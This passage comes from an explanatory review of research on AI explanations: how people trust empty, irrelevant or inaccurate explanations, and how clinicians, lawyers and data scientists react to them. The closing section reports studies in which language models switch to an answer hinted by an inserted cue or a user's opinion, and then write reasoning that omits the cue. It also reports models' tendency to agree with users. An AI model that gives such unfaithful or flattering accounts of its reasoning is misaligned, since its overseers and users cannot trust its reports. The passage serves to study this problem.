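| agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

These groups are too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers describe the answers without testing them statistically. All the participants had a background in IT, so the empty explanations worked even on people who knew about computers. The app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm, so the detailed explanations were inaccurate too, and people trusted them at least as much as the empty ones.

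A larger experiment measured satisfaction and learning separately. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for imaginary couples and single people to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as a statement that the best age depends on the factors shown. The third got useful ones, such as advice that people with long lives ahead should claim later because their monthly payments will be higher. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without help.

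The group with useful explanations was wrong by an average of 2.52 years on the test, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty ones (*p* = 0.0025) and 2.87 for the group with none. But both groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of what people learn. The researchers had also expected people to like an empty explanation better than none, but found no significant difference in how satisfied these two groups were with the practice session. The explanations came from the researchers and described a pension calculator, not a trained model.

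*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a placebo effect from written explanations of energy forecasts. The explanations made judges more confident but no more accurate, apparently because of the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers, so the result is weak evidence about people. The effect was also uneven. In one of the five experiments, adding a written description of the figures raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant (*p* = 0.62).

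### Overrated understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work much better than they do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated themselves again. The ratings fell, and they stayed low after the students tried to answer a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick a lock.

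Further studies in the same paper found much less overconfidence about facts, procedures and the plots of films. One likely reason is that people often test themselves on these. Someone who tries to name a capital city, for example, soon finds out whether they know it. Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. People seem to mistake seeing or naming the parts for knowing how they work together.

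The finding that people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something has replicated well. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered experiments in which people tried to explain political policies, and their ratings of their understanding fell again. The experiments did not reproduce a more famous claim from 2013, that people's political opinions become more moderate when they discover their ignorance in this way.

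Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read explanations of a model. They ran a supervised study with 40 participants and an online one with 107, using a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP contributions for individual predictions. From these, participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

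Explanations of single predictions seem especially likely to produce this illusion. A bank customer who sees that low income added 17.5 points to one applicant's risk may think he now knows how low income affects the model's scores, although its effect depends on the applicant's debts. Seeing the list of contributions, like seeing the parts of a lock, may make him overestimate how much he understands. He is unlikely to notice his mistake until someone asks him to predict another applicant's score.

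Getting explanations from a computer may make the illusion worse. In the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) cites experiments in which searching the internet for explanations increased the illusion, and reports that talking to ChatGPT also increases it.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that irrelevant science can make a bad explanation more satisfying. They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation of this finding was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge, and the bad one restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

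Among 81 people without training in neuroscience, the additional, irrelevant sentence raised the average rating of the bad explanations from clearly unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It had a similar effect on 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience. It did not improve the 48 experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) again found that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant neuroscience, and that adding pictures of brains made no difference. Robert Michael and colleagues had already found in 2013, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, that a brain image had almost no effect on how convincing an article was. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) found the same preference in other sciences. For example, people preferred explanations in biology that mentioned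 irrelevant chemistry, so the attraction may lie in any reference to smaller parts or more basic processes.

These participants were not judging machine-learning models. If the effect also applies to explanations of these models, lay people would find a heat map more convincing with a caption about "layer 4 activations" than without one, even if they learned nothing from the caption.

### Are short explanations more convincing than long ones?

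Many designers of explanations assume that shorter is better, and some psychological research supports them. In experiments that Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people read about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both, or two diseases that each caused one. Nearly everyone chose the single disease when they had no other information. When Lombrozo told them how common the diseases were, people still favoured the single disease unless the figures made two diseases much more likely.

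This preference can lead people to the less probable explanation. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, and each of the other two affects one in 20. If the two are independent, one alien in 400 has both, so the pair is two and a half times as likely as the single disease.

People don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues had people rate answers to everyday questions from Reddit, and found that people preferred answers that mentioned more causes.

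Fürnkranz and colleagues also found no general preference for short explanations. They used a learning program to produce pairs of rules, one short and one long, about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities. The rules in a pair applied to about the same number of cases, so the longer rule wasn't more specialised. Across five experiments on what makes rules plausible, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments. The researchers found no evidence that people considered the shorter rules more plausible, and people weakly preferred the longer ones in two of the four subjects.

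People may believe an inaccurate explanation because it is detailed. In the mushroom data, one rule classes a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul. Another does so if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule picks out more than 2,100 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first is easier to apply, but Fürnkranz and colleagues think longer rules like the second look more convincing because they describe the mushroom more fully. They compare this to a well-known error in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that covers all the same cases.

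The researchers chose topics in which participants would understand a rule but couldn't reliably tell whether it was true, and told them they didn't have to check the facts. They expected participants to rely on common sense instead, much like someone reading an explanation of a model.

The two sets of results may not conflict, because Lombrozo varied the number of separate causes, while Fürnkranz and colleagues varied the number of conditions in a rule. People may like an explanation with one cause and plenty of supporting detail. A model can also be easy to use without being more convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which people answered questions about small models faster and more accurately than about large ones. In the apartment experiments, participants were best at predicting the output of the two-input model, but they didn't follow its predictions any more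 closely.

An explanation's length and simplicity don't show whether it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two possible highlights of a long review that both praises and criticises a book holder. One is easier to understand, but they consider it far less useful because the program that chose it must have made hidden decisions about the rest of the review.

### People's reasons for their own choices

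People also give each other inaccurate explanations, often sincerely. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour, and argued that people often have no direct access to the processes that cause it. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. The shoppers explained their choice by the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

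Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices with the same general theories they apply to other people's. For example, shoppers believe that people choose stockings for their quality, so they give quality as the reason for their own choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants judged a job applicant and reported which facts about her had influenced them. Their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard what kinds of facts were in the file. The reports mostly did not match the facts' measured effects. A listener who shares the speaker's theory will find the speaker's reason convincing even when it is wrong.

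Critics have questioned how much these experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that researchers found many of the effects only by comparing groups, while each participant saw just one condition and so had nothing to compare it with. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are thinking during a task, and make mistakes mainly when asked afterwards to explain why they did what they did.

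Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggested a different explanation for the stocking choices. Shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, switching to each new pair unless it seemed worse. They would still have chosen by comparing quality, but position would have influenced which pair they compared last. "I chose it for the knit" would then be a partly accurate report of the comparison, but it would omit the effect of position, which decided the choice.

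In a 2005 experiment that did not rely on comparing groups, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The experiment shows that a person can give a wrong reason without hesitating or meaning to deceive, though it doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are usually wrong.

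### Choosing explanations because users like them

If people can't recognise inaccurate explanations, developers can't identify accurate ones by asking people which they like. Lipton warned against designing post-hoc explanations to satisfy subjective demands, because developers may, intentionally or not, end up with an algorithm that gives misleading but plausible explanations. He compared this to hiring and university admissions, where officials have claimed to choose people for qualities such as leadership while discriminating by race or sex.

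An explanation can be convincing without being accurate. Suppose a hospital trains a program to write explanations that doctors rate highly. For film *x* and classifier output *y*, the program looks for the explanation *e* with the highest average rating, *R*(*x*, *y*, *e*). This rating depends on the classifier's output but not on how the classifier reached it. If one classifier relies on scanner marks and another on opacities, and both return 0.924 for the same film, the program will write the same explanation for both.

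To favour accurate explanations, the hospital has to add a measure of accuracy:

*R*(*x*, *y*, *e*) + *λ* × *A*(*f*, *x*, *e*)

Here *A* measures how accurate *e* is about the classifier *f*, and *λ* is the weight the hospital gives to accuracy. Suppose doctors rate "because of the opacity" 6 out of 7 and "because of the scanner mark" 2. If the hospital measures accuracy by comprehensiveness, the two explanations score 0.043 and 0.742. The accurate explanation gets the higher total only if *λ* is above about 5.7. If *λ* is 0, accuracy doesn't affect the total, and more training will only make the program better at producing explanations that doctors rate highly.

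Researchers who keep whichever explanation methods users prefer are making the same kind of selection as a program trained on users' ratings, and it can have the same effect. Herman compares this with machine translation, where developers also rely on people's judgments but aim to match what people do. A translation that readers find natural has met much of its purpose, but an explanation they find natural may still be inaccurate, because the model may not work in a way that seems natural to anyone.

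Ratings are also poor guides to how well people perform. In the experiments reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI system's help. In the pension experiment, participants who did better on the test thought the explanations had helped them more (a correlation of magnitude 0.32). Shymanski and colleagues suspect that people were partly rating their own success.

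Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. In their experiment, eight more people trusted the algorithm with detailed explanations than with no explanations, but only one more than with empty ones. Comparing real explanations with empty ones can show whether the content of an explanation matters, but not whether readers can tell accurate content from inaccurate. To test that, researchers would also need a group that reads explanations that are detailed and believable but false. Shymanski and colleagues left such explanations out of their experiment, but they suggest that others compare them with empty and useful ones.

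## Are practitioners harder to mislead?

Practitioners are usually harder to mislead than lay people about whether a model's answer is right, but not about how the model reached it. A doctor's medical knowledge helps her notice a wrong diagnosis or a reason that makes no medical sense. But it doesn't cover how a particular model works, so she can easily accept an inaccurate explanation of a correct diagnosis. Data scientists know more about models, but many of them misread explanations too.

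### Knowing the subject and knowing the tools

*Subject knowledge* is what a radiologist knows about lungs or a lawyer knows about bail. *Tool knowledge* is an understanding of how models and explanation methods work, including what a saliency map can and can't show.

The invented X-ray classifier, which depends mostly on a scanner mark, can show which errors each kind of knowledge catches. Suppose a program explains every high score with the words "because of the opacity". A film with the mark and a clear lung gets a high score. A doctor looks for the opacity, doesn't find one, and dismisses both the score and the explanation. The next film has both the mark and an opacity, and also gets a high score. This time the doctor finds the opacity and agrees with the diagnosis. Everything she can check is true, but she can't tell from the film what the classifier did with the opacity.

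An engineer with no medical training could show that the second explanation was wrong by removing the opacity and running the classifier again, since the score would barely fall. But the engineer might not be able to tell that the lung on the first film was clear.

| Error | Does subject knowledge help? | Does tool knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer is wrong | Often | Not much in a single case |
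| The explanation says something false about the patient | Often | Not much |
| The answer is right, but the explanation misdescribes the model | Rarely | Yes, if the reader can run tests on the model |
| The explanation is accurate, but the reader misunderstands it | Rarely | Yes, if the reader knows that particular method |

An example of the last error is reading a Shapley value as the effect of changing one input. Loan officers could easily make this mistake, because they won't learn how Shapley values work from experience with loans.

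### Skin diagnoses by lay people, students and physicians

The largest recent comparison of lay people and clinicians is *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, which Xu, Hu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people looked at images of skin with an AI system's help. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes four kinds of help: only a prediction with a confidence level, or a prediction with similar images, a heat map, or a written explanation from a language model.

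According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), lay participants judging whether a mole was cancerous followed the AI more when they were given written explanations, whether the AI was right or wrong. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4% with explanations, more than with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with explanations, compared with 14.6% with the prediction alone. They also often became more confident in their wrong answers.

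If these figures are percentage points, written explanations help lay users on balance only when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, the point at which 0.61 × 13.4 roughly equals 0.39 × 21.1. Lay participants did improve overall, but Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe this was because the team had trained very good models for the task.

Primary care physicians were much more resistant. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, reports that their accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. AI help improved their diagnoses overall, by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not significant. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

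Comparing the physicians with the lay participants doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the two groups had different tasks. The lay participants answered yes or no, while the physicians gave a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they saw. A physician could therefore add the AI's suggestion to the list without giving up her own. The medical students are a better comparison because they had the same task as the physicians, and Columbia DBMI reports that they deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did.

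Xu's explanation is that an experienced physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against it, while a novice uses the reasons to form an opinion. Evidence on timing supports this. Physicians deferred more to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own judgment, especially if it came with a written explanation. People in the apartment experiments were also better at correcting the model's mistakes when they had first set a price themselves. Subject knowledge seems to protect people best when they use it before reading the explanation.

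A physician who rejects a bad rationale in this kind of test has found an error in what it says about skin. She might not notice if a medically sound rationale had nothing to do with how the AI reached its prediction.

### Sound medicine attached to a wrong answer

Medical knowledge can even make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to review 80 chest X-rays each. The participants were trained to read X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both.

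The researchers told participants that each set came from a different AI model, but the same image classifier produced all the suggestions. The classifier was correct 70% of the time. A text generator received each suggestion and then wrote an explanation for it. The generator had learned from explanations in real radiology reports, so it wrote the kinds of things radiologists write. Three radiologists rated the medical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues point out that medical correctness is different from accuracy about the model.

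Across all the films, participants did about equally well with any type of explanation or none. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only written reasons were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw written reasons and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. If the written reasons for a wrong suggestion were relatively sound medically, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

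The example below uses the researchers' names for the four combinations.

| | The AI is wrong | The AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation rated low by radiologists** | *Revealing*: poor reasons for a collapsed area of lung help the doctor reject the suggestion | *Confusing*: poor reasons for inhaled food or fluid make the doctor doubt a correct suggestion |
| **Explanation rated high by radiologists** | *Misleading*: good reasons for bleeding in the lung persuade the doctor to accept a wrong suggestion | *Convincing*: good reasons for pneumonia help the doctor accept a correct suggestion |

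Doctors judged the AI's suggestion by how medically sound its explanation was. This works in the revealing and convincing cases, where showing both text and a saliency map raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. In the misleading and confusing cases, saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Written reasons had less effect on how well doctors told right suggestions from wrong ones, because they tended to agree with the AI even when the text was poor.

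Participants nevertheless liked written reasons best and saliency maps least. On average, they also thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written reasons, although the two were equally accurate.

These doctors and students were easier to mislead than the physicians in the skin study. One possible reason is that they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation together with the X-ray, so they had no chance to form an opinion first. The group also included students, and all participants were working outside their specialty.

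### Correct alerts with conflicting explanations

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues looked at cases where the answer was right but the explanations varied. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The participants saw a prototype that warned of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead, with three contributing factors chosen by each of two explanation methods.

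In one case, the top factor from the first method matched the vital sign that later set off the hospital's ordinary alarm, but none of the factors from the second method did. In another, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. Neither disagreement worried the clinicians much, as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient anyway, and three of them said that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision.

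This is a reasonable way to use an alert, because the explanation only affects what a nurse checks first. If the tool lists a patient's breathing as the reason for the alert and the real problem is her blood pressure, the nurse at the bedside can measure both.

Judging a tool by its correct alerts is a less reasonable way to decide whether to keep using it. Suppose a model predicts deterioration mainly from the fact that a doctor has ordered an urgent blood test. Its alerts would often be correct, but they would come after the doctor had already noticed the problem. If an explanation cited the patient's heart rate instead, it would seem sensible at the bedside, and clinicians who judged the tool by its correct alerts would have no reason to look further.

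The interviews also show how clinicians choose between conflicting explanations. Twelve of the 14 said they trusted a tool more if it matched their own understanding of the patient. One senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". A match with the patient's vital signs shows that an explanation makes sense for that patient, but the model may have relied on something else.

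Rahman and colleagues chose only correct alerts, so their interviews can't show how clinicians would respond to a wrong alert with a convincing explanation. They also recorded only what the participants said they would do. None of them had used an AI-driven decision tool in their work, and three had used only paper charts.

### Heat maps that could have revealed a biased model

An accurate explanation doesn't help much if practitioners don't know what to look for. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions and looked at X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

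Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half the participants saw only predictions, while the others also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted areas of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| AI help | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 percentage points |
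| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from biased models by about two points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is still possible.

These clinicians knew that pneumonia doesn't show up in the bones. To use that knowledge, they also had to realise that a highlighted bone meant the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. About two-thirds of them didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased. Their limited knowledge of AI is therefore a likely reason why the maps didn't help, but this is only an inference, because the researchers didn't compare clinicians with and without AI training.

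The graduate students in the husky experiment did much better with a similar clue, but they knew about machine learning and were judging the classifier itself, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose patients.

### Legal readers and a biased bail model

An explanation can also mislead lawyers if it leaves out the factor they would object to. In *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani showed explanations of a bail model to 47 people with legal training. The model used race and gender, which the participants considered improper grounds for a bail decision. Most of those who read an explanation that mentioned these factors did not trust the model. Those who read a misleading explanation that cited only factors they considered proper were far more willing to trust it.

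The participants' legal knowledge was correct and they applied it sensibly, but it could only help them judge the factors they were shown. They had no way to find out which factors were missing. Someone would have had to test the model to discover that it used race, for instance by changing a defendant's recorded race and checking whether the output changed.

This small study shows that professional standards can make a misleading explanation more persuasive, because it contains exactly the reasons the profession accepts. The study measured trust in a model that no court was using, so it doesn't show how often such an explanation would change a judge's ruling.

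### Do data scientists read explanations correctly?

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that many data scientists trusted explanation tools too much and used them wrongly, even though people who build models should be the best protected against inaccurate or confusing explanations. The researchers watched 11 data scientists use two tools, then surveyed 197 more. One tool was SHAP, and the other produced a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so people can see each input's effect on a graph.

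The researchers used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and planted some common faults in the data. For example, they replaced the real ages of some high earners with the average, 38, which made 38 look like an especially lucrative age. One participant noticed the spike on the graph and couldn't explain it, but accepted it because the tool showed it so clearly.

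The graph accurately described the model, which did give 38-year-olds a higher chance of a large income. The participant mistakenly accepted this as a fact about people, when it came from a fault in the data. Ordinary knowledge of the world should have made the participant doubt it, since there is no obvious reason why people would earn more at 38 than at 37 or 39.

Few of the participants could accurately describe what the tools' graphs showed. Experience building models is therefore not enough to ensure that someone can reliably interpret a particular explanation method.

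Data scientists have an advantage that these studies didn't fully test. They can run the model again with a different input, retrain it without a suspicious column, or compare the explanation with one from a scrambled network. A doctor using a hospital's software usually can't do any of these. But knowing the tools doesn't help data scientists much unless they routinely run such checks, because they can see little more in a graph than a careful lay person can.

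### Belief, reliance and decision quality

Some of these studies seem to conflict because they measured different things. *Belief* covers what people think or say about a model, including their trust in it and their confidence. *Reliance* is how much the model changes what they do. *Decision quality* is how often they are right, or how close they come to the right answer. An explanation can affect one of these without affecting the others.

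Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), measured all three. They also measured *appropriate reliance*, which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is better than one's own and not when it is worse. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old and a sonographer first estimates 215. Ignoring a model estimate of 205 would be under-reliance, while moving towards a model estimate of 230 would be over-reliance.

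Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which nobody had trained them to do. Each person assessed 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images, on the principle that "this looks like that".

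The model's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Explanations cut it further, to 14.3, but this change was not significant (*p* = 0.6). That test treated the two stages as if they involved different people. Comparing each person's own results, which the paper lists, gives a *p*-value of about 0.35, which is also not significant. Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance did not change significantly either, although participants became slightly more confident (from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5).

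Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six participants did better with explanations and four did worse, with changes in error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One person's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another, who wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", went from 97% agreement to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

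The model was much better at this task than the participants, with an average error of 9.4 days when used alone. Anyone who followed it more closely was therefore likely to improve, even without understanding it any better, so better decisions are weak evidence that an explanation has taught someone how a model works. Following the model more closely can't explain all of the improvement, though, because one participant improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the model on only 37% of images.

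Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, though a study of ten people could have detected only a very strong pattern. Experience clearly mattered in the skin study, but this difference may be because the physicians had experience diagnosing skin conditions, while none of the sonographers had experience judging age by eye.

Other studies mainly measured belief. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, asked 39 hospital nurses and physicians to assess five artificial patients that a model had placed at high risk. The participants said that feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it, with attributions having the strongest effect. The explanations also changed which facts about the patient the participants ranked as most important. The clinicians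 thus took a description of the model as evidence about the patient. They didn't have to predict the model's output for new patients, so their reports don't establish whether they understood it.

The most favourable result for explanations comes from studies of dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations in dermatologists' own terms increased their confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with AI suggestions alone. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that explanations also raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7% (*p* = 0.013), counting melanomas and harmless moles equally. However, 20 of them did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did not change.

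| Study | Belief | Reliance | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | More confident, even when wrong | Increased | Better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Confidence matched correctness better | Increased if they saw the AI's suggestion first | No significant difference |
| Kayser and colleagues, text | Preferred to other explanations | Agreed more with the AI | No overall difference, but worse than with maps when the AI was wrong |
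| Nicolson and colleagues | Slightly more confident, no more trusting | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | Not compared here | Not compared here | No significant difference |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Not compared here | Not compared here | Improved by 2.8 points |
| Brown and colleagues | More trust and reported understanding | Changed their ranking of patient data | Not measured |
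| Rahman and colleagues | Little concern about conflicting explanations | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | More trust if the explanation hid race and gender | Not measured | Not measured |

The results for decision quality are less contradictory than they appear. For practitioners, explanations usually add little to the benefit of seeing the prediction itself. The dermatologists' gain was real but small, and they were working on a familiar task with explanations in their own vocabulary. That vocabulary may have helped them check the AI's suggestions, but it would also have made the explanations more believable, whether or not they described the model accurately.

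None of these decision-quality results shows whether practitioners can recognise an inaccurate explanation of a correct answer. To test this, researchers could show doctors the X-ray classifier's high score for a film with both a scanner mark and an opacity. Half the doctors would read "because of the opacity" and half "because of the scanner mark". All would then predict the classifier's score for a film with an opacity and no mark. Both groups might diagnose the first patient correctly, but doctors who believed the opacity explanation would probably expect too high a score for the second film.

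## Do language models' written explanations show how they reached their answers?

Language models' written explanations show only part of how the models reached their answers. A model can write several sensible steps and leave out the hint in the question that decided its answer. The explanations still help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions, but they are so fluent that readers can't tell the accurate ones from the inaccurate ones by reading them.

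### Why fluency is no guide to accuracy

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, computing each from the text so far. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly by human writers. This text includes many explanations, so the model learns what people tend to write when they explain a diagnosis or a sum. Later, people compare pairs of the model's responses, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones.

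Neither kind of training compares an explanation with the computation that produced the answer. The hospital program that learned to write whatever doctors rated highly was invented, but developers train real language models in much the same way. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) suspect that this is why models' justifications of their answers are so persuasive (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

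Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often match what the user already believes. They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, because it writes the explanation by the same process. This is slightly overstated, since most language models store intermediate results for earlier words and can use them when writing later ones, which makes some of the relevant information available. But the usual training doesn't reward a model for reporting that information correctly.

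### Reasons after the answer and reasoning before it

Reasons that a user asks for after a model has answered can't have influenced the answer. The model can, however, use reasoning it writes before answering, called a *chain of thought*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a juggler with 16 balls, half of them golf balls, and half of the golf balls blue. If the model first writes that there are 16 / 2 = 8 golf balls, it can use the 8 to work out that 4 are blue.

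Developers now train *reasoning models*, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of reasoning even when users don't ask for them. Users of commercial models often don't see these chains. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary, which could be inaccurate.

A model may also write a chain of thought that it doesn't need. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains short or inserted mistakes into them, and checked whether the model's answer changed. According to Wang and colleagues, the answers' dependence on the chain ranged from under 10% to over 60% across tasks. When the answer never changed, the chain was probably a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. But the model might also have filled in a deleted step from its own knowledge. Martin Tutek and colleagues therefore trained models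 to forget the content of a single step, then checked whether the answer changed.

A chain of thought can omit what decided the answer, even when the model needs the chain to reach it. Suppose the juggler question comes with a note that an expert thinks the answer is 8. The model might write that half of 16 is 8, stop there and answer 8. The answer follows from the written step, but without the note the model would have gone on to halve the 8.

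One might still expect a chain to be more accurate than reasons added afterwards, since only the chain can affect the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for eight models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers used software to remove one object, such as a backpack, from the picture in each of more than 5,000 examples. They measured how far this moved the model's probabilities for the possible answers:

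shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

If the probabilities of three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 60% and 10%, the shift is 0.4. An accurate explanation should mention a backpack if removing it causes a large shift, and can leave it out if removing it makes no difference. Reasons written after the answer followed this pattern more closely than chains of thought did. Some chains of thought omitted an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, or mentioned one whose removal hardly changed them.

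This test checks only whether the explanation mentions the object, so an explanation can pass while misdescribing the object's role. The software also made mistakes. The researchers checked 141 examples by hand and found that the edited picture and the description of the edit were correct in 88%.

### Inserting a cue that changes the answer

The standard test of a language model's explanation adds something to the question that ought to be irrelevant.

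1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. They keep the cases where the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. They count how many of the explanations in these cases mention the cue.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Another was a comment from the user, "I think the answer is A but I'm curious to hear what you think." When the cues pointed to wrong answers, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that agreed with a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

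The cues also changed the content of the reasoning. In one question, the model had to judge whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without a cue, it wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. With a cue favouring "implausible", it wrote that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. A reader who saw only this second explanation would conclude that the model hadn't learned the phrase.

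Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of cue. They found that when a cue had changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 (reported in *Lie to Me*, Young, 2026). Chains that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space didn't explain the omissions.

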